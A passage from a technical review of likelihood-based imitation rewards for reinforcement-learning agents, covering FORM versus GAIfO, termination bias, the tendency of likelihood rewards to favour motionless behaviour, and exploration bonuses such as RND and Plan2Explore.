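FORM, the earlier method by Jaegle and colleagues, includes the entropy term through its second model. Its reward is

rₜ = ln p_expert(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ) − ln p_agent(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

If both models are accurate, the expected sum of these rewards is −KL(q ‖ p), again leaving out the first frame. A transition earns a positive reward if the expert makes it more often than the agent does in the same situation. For example, if the expert model gives it probability 0.2 and the agent model gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. If the agent starts making this transition 80% of the time, the reward falls to ln 0.25, or −1.39. An agent that repeats only the expert's most common behaviour therefore loses reward, because it does so more often than the expert.

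The expert model is trained first, for 2 million steps, and then frozen. The agent model has the same architecture and keeps learning from the agent's recent transitions while the policy improves.

This makes the reward depend on the policy, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't expect. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the objective has an extra term, E_q[∇ ln q(x)], where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. But this term is always zero:

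E_q[∇ ln q(x)] = Σₓ q(x) ∇q(x) / q(x) = ∇ Σₓ q(x) = ∇1 = 0

The learning algorithm can therefore treat each reward as a fixed number. FORM also differs from adversarial imitation, even though its two terms have opposite signs, because its agent model is trained only to predict the agent, not to distinguish the agent from the expert.

### How well FORM imitates

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 DeepMind Control tasks. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 1,000 episodes. The observations were internal states of 6 to 78 numbers, so a small network was enough to model them. The network had three layers of 256 units and described the next state as a mixture of four Gaussian distributions.

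The main comparison was with GAIfO, the adversarial method that Torabi and colleagues introduced for recordings without actions. The table gives average returns over three runs for five of the tasks. The last column shows returns with an added gradient penalty like the one in AMP.

| Task | Expert | FORM | GAIfO | GAIfO with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 930.5 | 827.9 | 607.6 | 921.3 |
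| Quadruped Walk | 972.4 | 963.6 | 672.6 | 963.6 |
| Hopper Stand | 965.8 | 815.7 | 400.0 | 748.5 |
| Humanoid Stand | 905.9 | 704.6 | 4.9 | 856.2 |
| Humanoid Run | 736.6 | 691.1 | 0.6 | 683.4 |

Plain GAIfO failed completely on the humanoid tasks. With a tuned gradient penalty, it performed about as well as FORM. Across all 13 tasks, FORM's average was higher on four, tied on one and lower on eight, though the gap was less than 2% on five of those eight. So estimating both terms of the KL divergence works, but on clean state inputs it has no clear advantage over a well-tuned classifier.

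High returns don't always show that an agent has imitated the expert. In Cheetah Run, the largest number in the raw observation is the forward velocity, which is almost the same as the task reward, so an agent that increased every number in the observation would score well. Jaegle and colleagues therefore rescaled all the inputs to a similar range.

FORM also needed some regularisation. When the models learned to predict only the next state, the return on Humanoid Run was 266.1. When they also learned to predict states up to three steps ahead, it rose to 645.9, even though the reward still used only the next-step prediction. The researchers suspect that regularisation keeps the expert model from giving extremely low likelihoods to transitions that aren't in the recordings.

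They also found that the expert model's likelihood on its training data poorly predicted how well the agent would later imitate, so they had to train an agent on an expert model to find out whether it was good enough. One likely reason is that the training likelihood measures accuracy on expert behaviour, whereas a learning agent spends much of its time doing things the expert never did. VIPER's video models could have the same problem.

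### The cost of a second model for pixels

FORM's second model takes little compute when each observation is a few dozen numbers, but it would take a lot for video. Jaegle and colleagues expected pixel inputs to require larger, more complex models and make the method harder to use.

A video version of FORM would need a second transformer that keeps training for as long as the agent does. Its rewards would also go out of date as the policy changed. FORM handles this by recomputing rewards whenever the learner draws transitions from the replay buffer, which for video would mean running large models on the same frames repeatedly. VIPER's video models already took about four times as many processors as a DeepMind Control agent, so training a second one alongside the agent could easily take more computation than the agent itself. If the second model lagged behind the policy, that would also add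 errors to the reward.

In return, a second model could remove some of the noise in VIPER's reward. In the earlier example of a 64-code frame, a slight change in the background lowered the reward by 2.5 nats. If the change were equally hard for the expert model and the agent model to predict, the two penalties would cancel. FORM held up better than GAIfO when Jaegle and colleagues added irrelevant features to the observations, but they tested this with state vectors, not video.

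VIPER's exploration bonus substitutes for the entropy term and takes less compute. It doesn't cancel the effect of unpredictable backgrounds, and researchers have to choose its weight, beta, whereas the KL divergence fixes the relative weight of FORM's two terms.

### Negative rewards and early termination

VIPER's likelihood reward is never positive because its codes are discrete, whereas FORM uses Gaussian densities, whose logarithms have no such upper limit. Jaegle and colleagues limit them by setting a minimum standard deviation of 0.0001, but each number in the observation can still contribute up to 8.3 nats.

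If every episode has the same length, as on DeepMind Control, a reward that is always negative does no harm. Adding a constant to each reward would raise every return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the same.

The reward's sign matters when the agent can end an episode early. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually count rewards after the end as zero, which is better than any negative number. If an agent imitates the expert well for 100 steps and every frame scores −7.04, like the frame with the moving leg in the earlier example, its return with γ = 0.99 is about −446. Another agent that ends the episode on its first step, with a frame so strange that the model predicts it no better than a uniform guess would, gets a slightly higher return of −443.6.

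Adversarial imitation has the same problem when the reward is ln D, the logarithm of the discriminator's output. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias and reports that agents trained on this reward failed to learn when an episode could end in several ways. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. A learning method biased towards ending episodes does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn +1.

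Among VIPER's benchmarks, Atari is an obvious place to look for termination bias, because a player can lose a game early. The likelihood reward alone would favour losing quickly if good play kept producing frames with low likelihoods. Whether the bias affects a particular agent depends on the exploration bonus, which could make the total reward positive if it were large enough, and on whether the implementation shifts or rescales the log-likelihoods.

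One way to shift the reward is to subtract the score of a uniform guess. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes such a reward for agents built on vision-language models, calculated from the log-probability of the correct action. With four possible actions, a probability of 0.999 gives a reward of about +1.4, and 0.001 gives about −5.5. The reward is positive whenever the prediction is better than chance, but large penalties for improbable events can still outweigh the positive rewards.

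For a frame of 64 codes, this shift would add 443.6 to the reward. The frame with the moving leg would then earn about +437, giving the agent a strong reason to prolong the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how positive rewards can favor delay. In its example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The reward is −ln(1 − D), with D at one half for the move to state 2 and two thirds for the move to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78. An agent that goes back to state 1 once before finishing gets 2.44, even though the step back earns nothing.

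Subtracting the average score of the expert videos, as Huang and colleagues do when they standardise the reward in Diffusion Reward, would be a smaller shift. An agent that matches the expert then earns about zero per step, so it has little reason to shorten or prolong the episode. A worse agent still earns negative rewards on average and can gain by ending the episode early. FORM has a similar weakness, because its expected reward is zero when the agent's behaviour matches the expert's and negative otherwise. The bias is therefore strongest early in training, when the agent is furthest from the expert.

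Kostrikov and colleagues instead change what happens after the end of an episode. They treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves and learn a reward r_end for it. The final step's return becomes

R_T = r_T + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

If the expert's episodes usually continue, r_end should be low, and the agent no longer benefits from ending early. With a video model, researchers would have to choose this value themselves or add an artificial final frame to the expert videos. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that the approach is limited because an environment may have several kinds of ending, only some of which mean that the agent has completed the task.

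## Why maximising likelihood favours predictable and motionless behaviour

A likelihood reward is highest for frames that are easy to predict, and the easiest frame to predict is often one in which nothing has changed. The reward therefore has a predictability bias: it favours easily predicted behaviour over behaviour that is typical of the expert. There are four main causes:

- The most probable sequence of frames can be one that the expert hardly ever produces.
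- When the expert chooses at random what to do or when to do it, even a correct move lowers the reward.
- At high frame rates, consecutive frames are almost identical, so "no change" is usually a good prediction.
- The agent gets a reward at every step, so it can settle on a safe behaviour early in training and never learn a better one.

### Probable sequences and typical sequences

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. As with the 90% coin, the most probable sequence is all heads, but over 1,000 tosses its probability is about 10⁻²²². Any particular sequence with 600 heads is about 10⁷⁰ times less probable than that. But about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have 600 heads and only one is all heads, so real tosses give roughly 600 heads and in practice never 1,000. Information theorists call the sequences with roughly 600 heads typical. An agent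 that maximises likelihood still does best with all heads.

Continuous data can show the same gap. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) uses a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions as an example. The density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from it. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 intensities, and in that many dimensions the distance is about 111 standard deviations.

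Escontrela and colleagues also say that for models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the most likely image is often a background with no digit. They cite *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), but that paper's measurement used a model trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A completely black image scored 0.339 bits per dimension under that model, compared with 2.958 for real test images (lower means more likely).

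### An expert who waits before moving

Suppose a robot arm in the expert's videos begins at rest and, in each frame while it waits, has a probability of 0.1 of starting to move. Once it has started, every later frame is certain. Each frame of waiting scores ln 0.9, or −0.105. The frame in which the arm starts to move scores ln 0.1, or −2.303, and every frame after it scores zero.

Three agents learn from this reward. One never moves, one moves at once, and one copies the expert's random timing. The copying agent is still waiting before frame t with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. If it is, its average score for the frame is −0.325, because the choice between waiting and starting has the same entropy as the 90% coin described earlier. Its average total over T frames is therefore

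−0.325 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ) / 0.1

| Behaviour | Likelihood only, 20 frames | Likelihood only, 40 frames | With entropy term, 20 frames | With entropy term, 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moving | −2.11 | −4.21 | −2.11 | −4.21 |
| Moving at once | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Copying the expert's timing | −2.86 | −3.20 | 0 | 0 |

Over 20 frames, the best policy is to stay still, even though only 12% of the expert's videos of that length show no arm movement. Over 22 frames or more, it is better to move at once, because the total penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for starting to move.

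Copying the expert is never the best policy under likelihood alone, because its score is an average of the scores for everything the expert might do. Over 20 frames, those scores range from −2.11 for never moving to −4.30 for starting to move in the last frame.

With the entropy term from the KL divergence restored, copying becomes the best policy. The term is zero for the two agents with fixed behaviour, but it exactly cancels the copying agent's penalty.

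The arm's first movement in the example is what the expert would do, yet it earns the lowest reward of the episode. If the expert also chose at random which of four cups to reach for, the reward would fall by another 1.39 nats, whichever cup the agent chose. Escontrela and colleagues warn that a video model trained on unpredictable data may lead the agent to prefer states where the model is least uncertain. They expect this when the environment is random or the demonstrator is noisy.

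### How discounting changes the best policy

A discounted agent gives less weight to the later costs of waiting, whereas it pays the cost of starting at once in full. If the episode never ends, standing still has a return of ln 0.9 / (1 − γ), and moving at once has a return of ln 0.1. The two are equal when

γ = 1 − ln 0.9 / ln 0.1 ≈ 0.954

Below this discount factor, never moving is better. VIPER's agents use higher discount factors, 0.995 with DreamerV3 and 0.99 with DrQ, so both would do best to move immediately.

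But the threshold depends on how long the expert waits. If the expert starts with probability 0.01 per frame instead of 0.1, it takes about 100 frames to start on average, and the threshold rises to 0.998. Standing still would then be better for both of VIPER's agents. A rare but essential action, such as closing a gripper at an unpredictable moment, could have the same effect.

### High frame rates

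The clearest case of motionless agents comes from RLBench, where Escontrela and colleagues first trained the video model on every frame. The model gave high likelihoods to stationary trajectories, and the resulting policies rarely moved the arm or interacted with the scene. Using only every fourth frame for both training and the reward helped. The researchers suspect that the simulator's high control frequency and the arm's slow acceleration at the start of each demonstration partly caused the problem, since both leave very little movement between adjacent frames.

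Spacing the model's input frames further apart lowers the reward for staying still. Suppose a slowly moving arm crosses from one patch of the code grid to the next every eight frames, and the model can't predict when the next crossing is due. At the full frame rate, the codes stay the same in seven frames out of eight, so an arm that has stopped incurs a penalty of only 0.13 nats per frame. If the model receives only every fourth frame, the codes change half the time, and the penalty for a frame without change rises to 0.69 nats.

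A higher frame rate also makes the moment of starting harder to predict. Suppose the camera in the waiting expert example records twice as many frames per second while the expert behaves as before. Never moving still scores −2.11 over the same period. But the probability of starting in any given frame falls from 0.1 to 0.051, so moving at once scores −2.97 instead of −2.30.

### Short contexts

The number of earlier frames available to the model affects whether it can distinguish a pause from a pose mid-movement. For example, an expert's running stride might take ten frames and have nine poses, one of which lasts two frames. An agent can either copy this stride or hold the two-frame pose forever.

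| Earlier frames in the context | Average score per frame when running | Score per frame when holding the longest pose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.16 | −1.61 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | Extremely low |

With no earlier frames as context, holding the most common pose earns a higher reward than running. With one earlier frame, the model can predict most of the stride, but repeating that pose is still plausible. With two, the model can detect that the expert has already held the pose for its full length and must now move on.

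This fits the stationary behaviour that Escontrela and colleagues expect from a model without context. The bias doesn't require exact probabilities, since the agents that held still under the BYOL model also earned a high reward for it. A still scene gives that model nearly the same target every time, so its prediction error is small.

### Getting stuck early in training

Even when moving is the best policy, the agent may not discover it. Escontrela and colleagues point out that an agent trained only on a dense reward such as the log-likelihood can converge early to a local optimum, a policy better than any similar one but not the best overall.

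Over 40 frames in the example of the waiting expert, moving at once scores 1.91 nats more than never moving, provided the agent moves as well as the expert. Suppose that each clumsy frame lowers the score by 6.93 nats, the negative log-likelihood of a single code with a probability of 1/1,024. Moving then scores higher than standing still only if the agent averages fewer than 0.28 clumsy frames per episode. Until it is that skilled, attempts to move lower its return, and the learning algorithm makes them less frequent. A sparse task reward doesn't create this problem, because standing still and failing both receive zero.

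DreamerV3 could make the problem worse at first. It trains the policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps and uses a learned estimate of later rewards. Over 15 frames, never moving scores −1.58 and moving immediately scores −2.30, so standing still looks better until the estimate reflects the lower rewards that later result from waiting.

A likelihood reward can lower an agent's performance even when other rewards encourage it to move. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, added VIPER's reward to a sparse task reward and an exploration bonus. On 12 Meta-World tasks, the average final success rate was 39.9% with VIPER's reward and 56.8% without it. On four tasks from ManiSkill, another robot benchmark, it was 40.9% with VIPER's reward and 74.6% without it. These averages don't show whether the agents stood still, and a badly scaled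 reward could also have lowered them.

Li and colleagues argue that a likelihood measures how well a frame agrees with the expert's videos, but not whether the agent is doing better than it was a moment ago. Their own method, DiTaR, rewards the change in a score:

rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋Δ)

Here e is a prediction error in a learned representation of the task, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. An agent whose prediction error stays low and constant earns zero before the reward is rescaled, so it can't collect reward indefinitely by staying in a predictable state. DiTaR reached success rates of 94.3% on Meta-World and 87.5% on ManiSkill. It also learned from much more varied videos than VIPER did, so the change in the formula explains at most part of the difference.

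### Simple images and high likelihoods

In the examples so far, the video model's probabilities exactly match the expert's. Real models also tend to give high likelihoods to visually simple images, including images unlike anything in their training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored other images with it:

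| Images | Bits per dimension (lower means more likely) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers from the SVHN dataset | 2.389 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model gave images of house numbers, which it had never been trained on, higher likelihoods than photographs of the kind it was trained on. The same happened with two other types of model, and averaging five Glow models didn't prevent it. But a model trained on house numbers gave the photographs lower likelihoods than the house numbers.

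Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the variance of the images. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, and an approximation of the log-likelihood near the average implies that such images should score higher. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihoods.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) gives evidence against this explanation. Adding faint noise to the house numbers raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the photographs' 0.06262. Yet their likelihoods fell below those of the photographs.

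Lu and colleagues propose that trained networks favour simple images in general. One of their models, iGPT, is a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in order, much as VIPER's transformer predicts codes. They ranked photographs by iGPT's likelihoods and by how small each became under JPEG compression, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. When they trained iGPT on a single complex photograph, it still ranked the test images in nearly the same order as the fully trained model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. An untrained iGPT showed almost no preference for simple images. Another model, PixelCNN++, lost most of its usual ranking when trained on one image, so the effect isn't universal. Lu and colleagues leave its cause open.

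*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) uses the link between likelihood and complexity to correct the likelihood scores. The method adds more noise to images that are less similar to stored training examples. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar images and lowers their likelihoods relative to those of familiar images.

On the typicality account, the model may not be wrong. Samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, even though house numbers have higher likelihoods, just as 1,000 tosses of the biased coin never give 1,000 heads. If so, an agent that maximised likelihood would seek out the simple images, while one that matched the model's whole distribution would avoid them. Restoring the entropy term would then solve the problem, but it wouldn't help if the model did assign too much probability to simple images.

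These experiments scored still images without earlier frames, so they are only indirect evidence about VIPER. A robot arm that suddenly vanished would be very improbable given the frames before it, but once the arm had been out of view for a few frames, the plain background could score well.

### The same bias in video generation

Researchers who use prediction error to improve video generators have met a similar problem. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines WMReward, which selects the generated video that best agrees with the predictions of V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts features of future frames. In the paper's examples, WMReward ranked less plausible videos above ones in which a cup is compressed under a load, paper tears or paints blend.

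Zhang and colleagues correct for this by comparing each video with still versions of itself. They make two motionless clips, one by repeating the video's first frame and one by repeating its middle frame, then measure V-JEPA 2's average error on these clips and subtract its error on the video itself. Simple content alone no longer gives a video an advantage, because its still versions are easy to predict too. The full method, which also weights errors by place and time, raised the score on PhyGenBench, a test of physical realism, from 61.88 with the uncorrected reward to 65.00. Choosing at random among the same three candidates scored 62.08, so the uncorrected reward did no better than chance.

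Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PAVXploreRL* that a reward of this kind tended to favour static videos of robots. To counter this, they use a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. They compute its prediction for a robot that does nothing, and penalise generated videos that resemble that prediction.

However, a motionless scene doesn't always have a low prediction error. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports V-JEPA 2's errors on 273 short segments from ten videos. In each video, the segment with the highest error contained substantial motion, but six of the videos also had a high-error segment with almost no motion. An unusual scene can evidently be hard to predict even when it is still. A VIPER agent frozen in a pose that no expert would adopt may therefore receive a low reward.

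### When seeking predictability produces useful skills

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to make their experience as predictable as possible, and some of them learned impressive skills. SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) has no expert. It fits a simple probability model to the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode, and the reward is the log-probability of the next state under this model:

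rₜ = ln p_θₜ(sₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ stands for the model's parameters after t steps. The program updates them after every step and passes them to the policy, so the agent can take into account how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows or surviving. A nearly empty board keeps looking the same, while a neglected one fills up with new patterns. In a version of Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that sought novelty did badly on these tasks, creating ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and making the humanoid jump off the cliff.

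Berseth and colleagues attribute the successes to unstable environments, in which disruptive events happen unless the agent prevents them. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent and an agent that acts at random. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 below the random agent's, while the novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it. Random play was already almost as disorderly as possible, so SMiRL had a lot to prevent. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's entropy was only 2.9 below the random agent's, and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 above it. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

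Some tasks also needed an exploration bonus, because seeking novelty during training can help an agent find more predictable behaviour. In a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL on its own didn't explore enough to find the safe room. With a bonus for visiting new states, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. On a treadmill, a novelty bonus gave the humanoid a better walking gait.

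SMiRL can also imitate a target: when Berseth and colleagues filled the model's memory with a picture of a desired Tetris board, such as a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged blocks to resemble it. This is closer to VIPER, except that SMiRL keeps updating its model with the agent's own states. An agent that keeps doing the wrong thing can therefore make that behaviour familiar to the model, whereas VIPER freezes its model and so continues to compare the agent with the expert.

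### Predictable movement

An agent can move and still be predictable. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves back and forth between two states. It spends half its time in each, so the entropy of the states it visits is 0.69 nats, the same as a fair coin's. But anyone who knows its current state can predict the next one, so the entropy of each new step is close to zero.

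SMiRL's model doesn't account for the order of states, so its reward favours staying in one place. A video model with enough context can predict a regular movement almost perfectly, which is why VIPER's reward is compatible with a steady running gait. The bias is against variation that the model can't predict from its context, and ordinary movement is less often unpredictable in this way with long contexts and lower frame rates.

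Jarne Ornia and colleagues want robots to be predictable so that people can work near them safely. Their agents maximise the task reward minus a weighted measure of unpredictability. The task reward gives the agents a reason to act, and the weight determines how much task performance they give up to be more predictable.

VIPER has no task reward, so the outcome depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. In the DeepMind Control task of balancing a pole on a cart, an idle agent soon lets the pole fall. The expert's videos show a nearly still, upright pole, so the agent has to keep correcting the cart to produce the same frames, and the most predictable behaviour is also the competent one. In RLBench, an idle robot arm stays where it is. The expert's videos begin with an arm that is barely moving, so the agent can match those first frames without learning anything about the task.

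Swinging up a pendulum combines the two situations. A pendulum hanging straight down stays there without effort, while the expert swings it up and holds it steady at the top. Rewarding stillness is useful at the top, but the agent first has to give up the stillness at the bottom and make a series of clumsy swings. Yang and colleagues, who test XIPER on this task, still add an exploration bonus with a weight of 1 to the likelihood reward.

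## Exploration bonuses and other ways out of poor local optima

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar things, which can make up for the likelihood it loses through clumsy first attempts. In the example of the expert who waits before moving, moving at once was the best policy over 40 frames, but it beat standing still only if the agent averaged fewer than 0.28 clumsy frames per episode. A beginner with two clumsy frames per episode scores −16.17 if it moves and −4.21 if it stands still, so likelihood alone teaches it to stand still. Suppose each frame of movement earns a bonus of 0.3 because it is new, while standing still earns none because the agent has seen those frames many times. The beginner's total for moving rises to −4.17, slightly better than standing still. With practice, clumsy frames become rarer, and eventually moving scores higher even without the bonus.

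Escontrela and colleagues used two bonuses of this kind: Random Network Distillation (RND) for agents trained with DrQ, and Plan2Explore for agents trained with DreamerV3.

### Random Network Distillation

RND gives a bonus for frames unlike those the agent has already visited. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built it from two neural networks that each turn a frame into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network g learns to reproduce the target's output. Each step of training goes as follows:

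1. The agent acts and receives a new frame xₜ₊₁.
2. The program feeds the frame to both networks.
3. The bonus is the squared distance between their outputs, bₜ = ‖g(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖².
4. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor to reduce this error on the frames the agent has collected.

The target's output only gives the predictor something to learn, and the predictor learns to match it only on frames similar to those in its training data. Suppose each visit to a frame cuts the predictor's error there by 10%, which cuts the squared error by 19%. A bonus that starts at 1 then falls to 0.12 after ten visits and to less than 0.01 after 22.

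In a real network, each visit also lowers the error on similar frames. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it received, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. Ordinary gradient descent didn't generalise so far that the predictor copied the target everywhere, which answers the objection that a good enough predictor might leave nothing to explore.

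An agent given a simpler bonus, its error in predicting the next frame, could spend all its time watching static on a television, because static is unpredictable. RND avoids the worst of this problem because the target's output is a deterministic function of the frame it receives, so the predictor can in principle learn it perfectly.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes two weaknesses in how RND measures novelty. Equally new states can start with very different bonuses, and the bonuses remain inconsistent after a lot of training. To address this, its method trains the predictor on a random distribution of targets instead of a single network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) similarly draws the target's output from a normal distribution, and analyses how the bonus converges.

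### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore gives an agent a bonus for actions whose results its models predict differently from one another. Dreamer agents learn a model of the environment, which summarises the frames so far in a compact state sₜ. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) added an ensemble of small networks to the original Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3. Each network takes the state and an action and predicts hₜ₊₁, an encoded version of the next frame. The original ensemble had five networks, and VIPER's has ten.

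The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bₜ = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. If five of the ten networks predict 0.2 for some number in the encoding and the other five predict 0.8, that number contributes 0.1 to the bonus. Once all ten predict 0.5, it contributes nothing.

The networks' predictions differ at first because the networks start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which introduced this kind of bonus, explains that the predictions converge wherever the agent has gathered enough data, and should also converge for similar places it hasn't visited.

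Unlike RND, Plan2Explore can compute its bonus without the next frame, so the agent can imagine a sequence of actions and seek out states it expects to be new. Sekar and colleagues argue that this is more efficient than rewarding novelty in retrospect, since a state is less new once the agent has been there. Their agents explored DeepMind Control from images without any reward, and the models they learned were good enough to train policies for standing, walking, running and flipping afterwards. These policies performed nearly as well as an agent that had the true rewards throughout. On these tasks, the bonus evidently leads to the kinds of movement that a likelihood reward can then select from.

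### Why neither bonus replaces the entropy term

Escontrela and colleagues present the exploration bonus as a substitute for the entropy term of the KL divergence. The entropy term rewards an agent for producing varied videos throughout training, whereas RND and Plan2Explore reward it for encountering what it has not yet learned, so their bonuses run out as it learns.

When the ball bounces left or right at random, each bounce lowers the agent's likelihood reward by 0.69 nats, and the entropy term would add the same amount back. Plan2Explore's networks minimise squared error, so each learns to predict the average of the two outcomes. Their disagreement then falls to zero, even though the next bounce is still unpredictable. RND's bonus fades once frames of both outcomes are familiar. In either case, each bounce still reduces the agent's reward, and the bonus no longer offsets the loss.

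Sekar and colleagues derive their bonus from a quantity called information gain, which shows exactly what it leaves out. If w stands for the unknown parameters of the environment, the information gain from an action is

I(hₜ₊₁; w | sₜ, aₜ) = H(hₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − H(hₜ₊₁ | w, sₜ, aₜ)

The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about the result of the action. The formula subtracts the second, which is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the environment perfectly. The difference measures the agent's ignorance of the environment, so the bonus doesn't reward random bounces. It also takes the action as given, so it doesn't reward the agent for varying its actions in a familiar situation. The entropy of the agent's videos comes only from random outcomes and varied actions, so it doesn't include the ignorance that the bonus measures.

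A bonus that fades completely can help the agent find a good policy, but once it is gone, the best policy is again the one that maximises likelihood alone. In the example of the waiting expert, such a bonus is enough over 40 frames, because moving at once has the highest likelihood. Over 20 frames, standing still has the highest likelihood, so the agent would have an incentive to return to it after the bonus faded.

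The bonus may take a long time to disappear in practice. Burda and colleagues keep the scale of their bonus steady by dividing it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the exploration returns, which would also slow its decline. VIPER's published pseudocode computes the bonus once, before storing the transition. DreamerV3's replay buffer holds a million transitions, so unless the program recomputes the bonuses, the agent can keep learning from rewards for things that stopped being new long ago.

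Some other bonuses do measure entropy. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes one that fits a simple probability model to the states the agent visits and rewards the agent with −ln p(sₜ₊₁), which is SMiRL's reward with the sign reversed. Under an accurate model, an agent that divides its time equally between 100 states receives about 4.6 per step, no matter how long it has been doing so. But this bonus measures the entropy of single states, and the KL divergence depends on the entropy of whole videos. An agent that repeats a fixed cycle of states, like the earlier one that moved back and forth, can keep receiving the bonus forever without varying its videos. FORM's second model, which predicts each state from the one before, comes closer to providing the missing entropy term.

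All these bonuses also make learning harder, because they change while the agent is trying to maximise them. The bonus for the same frame shrinks over time, and the agent can't tell why from the frame itself. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that in such cases there may be no optimal fixed rule from observations to actions. They solve this by giving the policy the statistics behind the bonus, such as the visit counts, as an extra input. That would be difficult with RND, because the part that changes is the predictor's entire set of weights.

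Burda and colleagues kept the two kinds of reward apart differently, by having their agent estimate the future bonus and the future task reward separately, so that each could have its own discount factor. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a higher discount factor for the task reward improved results, but a higher one for the bonus hurt exploration. They also kept counting future bonuses past the end of a game, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to get back. VIPER's formula adds the likelihood and the bonus into a single number, which rules out treating them separately in this way.

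### When the best policy explores badly

Even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly may explore badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. On its first step, the agent permanently chooses either to inspect the machine or to play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but turns off the display. Playing keeps the display on, showing partly random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. In both cases, the agent notices the alarm if it rings.

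Inspecting the machine is better exploration than playing, because an agent that has inspected it can still use a random number generator to produce everything the display might have shown. An agent that has played can't work out the answer that inspecting would have given it, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later.

| What the agent gets rewards for | What the best policy does |
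|---|---|
| Observations it has seen rarely | Plays, if it counts rewards over 64 steps or more |
| Observations it finds hard to predict | Plays, at every discount factor |
| Being able to influence what it observes | Plays, at every discount factor |
| Information gain | Inspects, at every discount factor |

The discount factors in the table are all below 1. Without discounting, information gain doesn't distinguish between the policies, because each eventually earns two bits. That is the agent's entire initial uncertainty about the alarm, so no policy can earn more. The display produces at least one new random bit every second step for as long as it is on. In a separate environment with three states, rewarding the entropy of the states visited also failed, because the best policy under that reward picks a state at random and stays there, without learning anything about the environment.

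Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always ranks the better explorer higher if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability. This is encouraging for Plan2Explore, whose bonus approximates information gain. But small changes to the measure can matter. An agent that maximises either of two other measures of how far its beliefs move will learn three facts one at a time when it could have learned all three and a fourth at once. Plan2Explore's bonus, the variance across ten networks' predictions, is a rougher approximation of information gain than either of those measures. The proofs also concern perfect maximisers, not agents that are still learning, and they don't cover ensemble disagreement or RND. RND's bonus shrinks as states become familiar, much as a count-based bonus does, so the alarm example is more of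 a warning for RND than for Plan2Explore.

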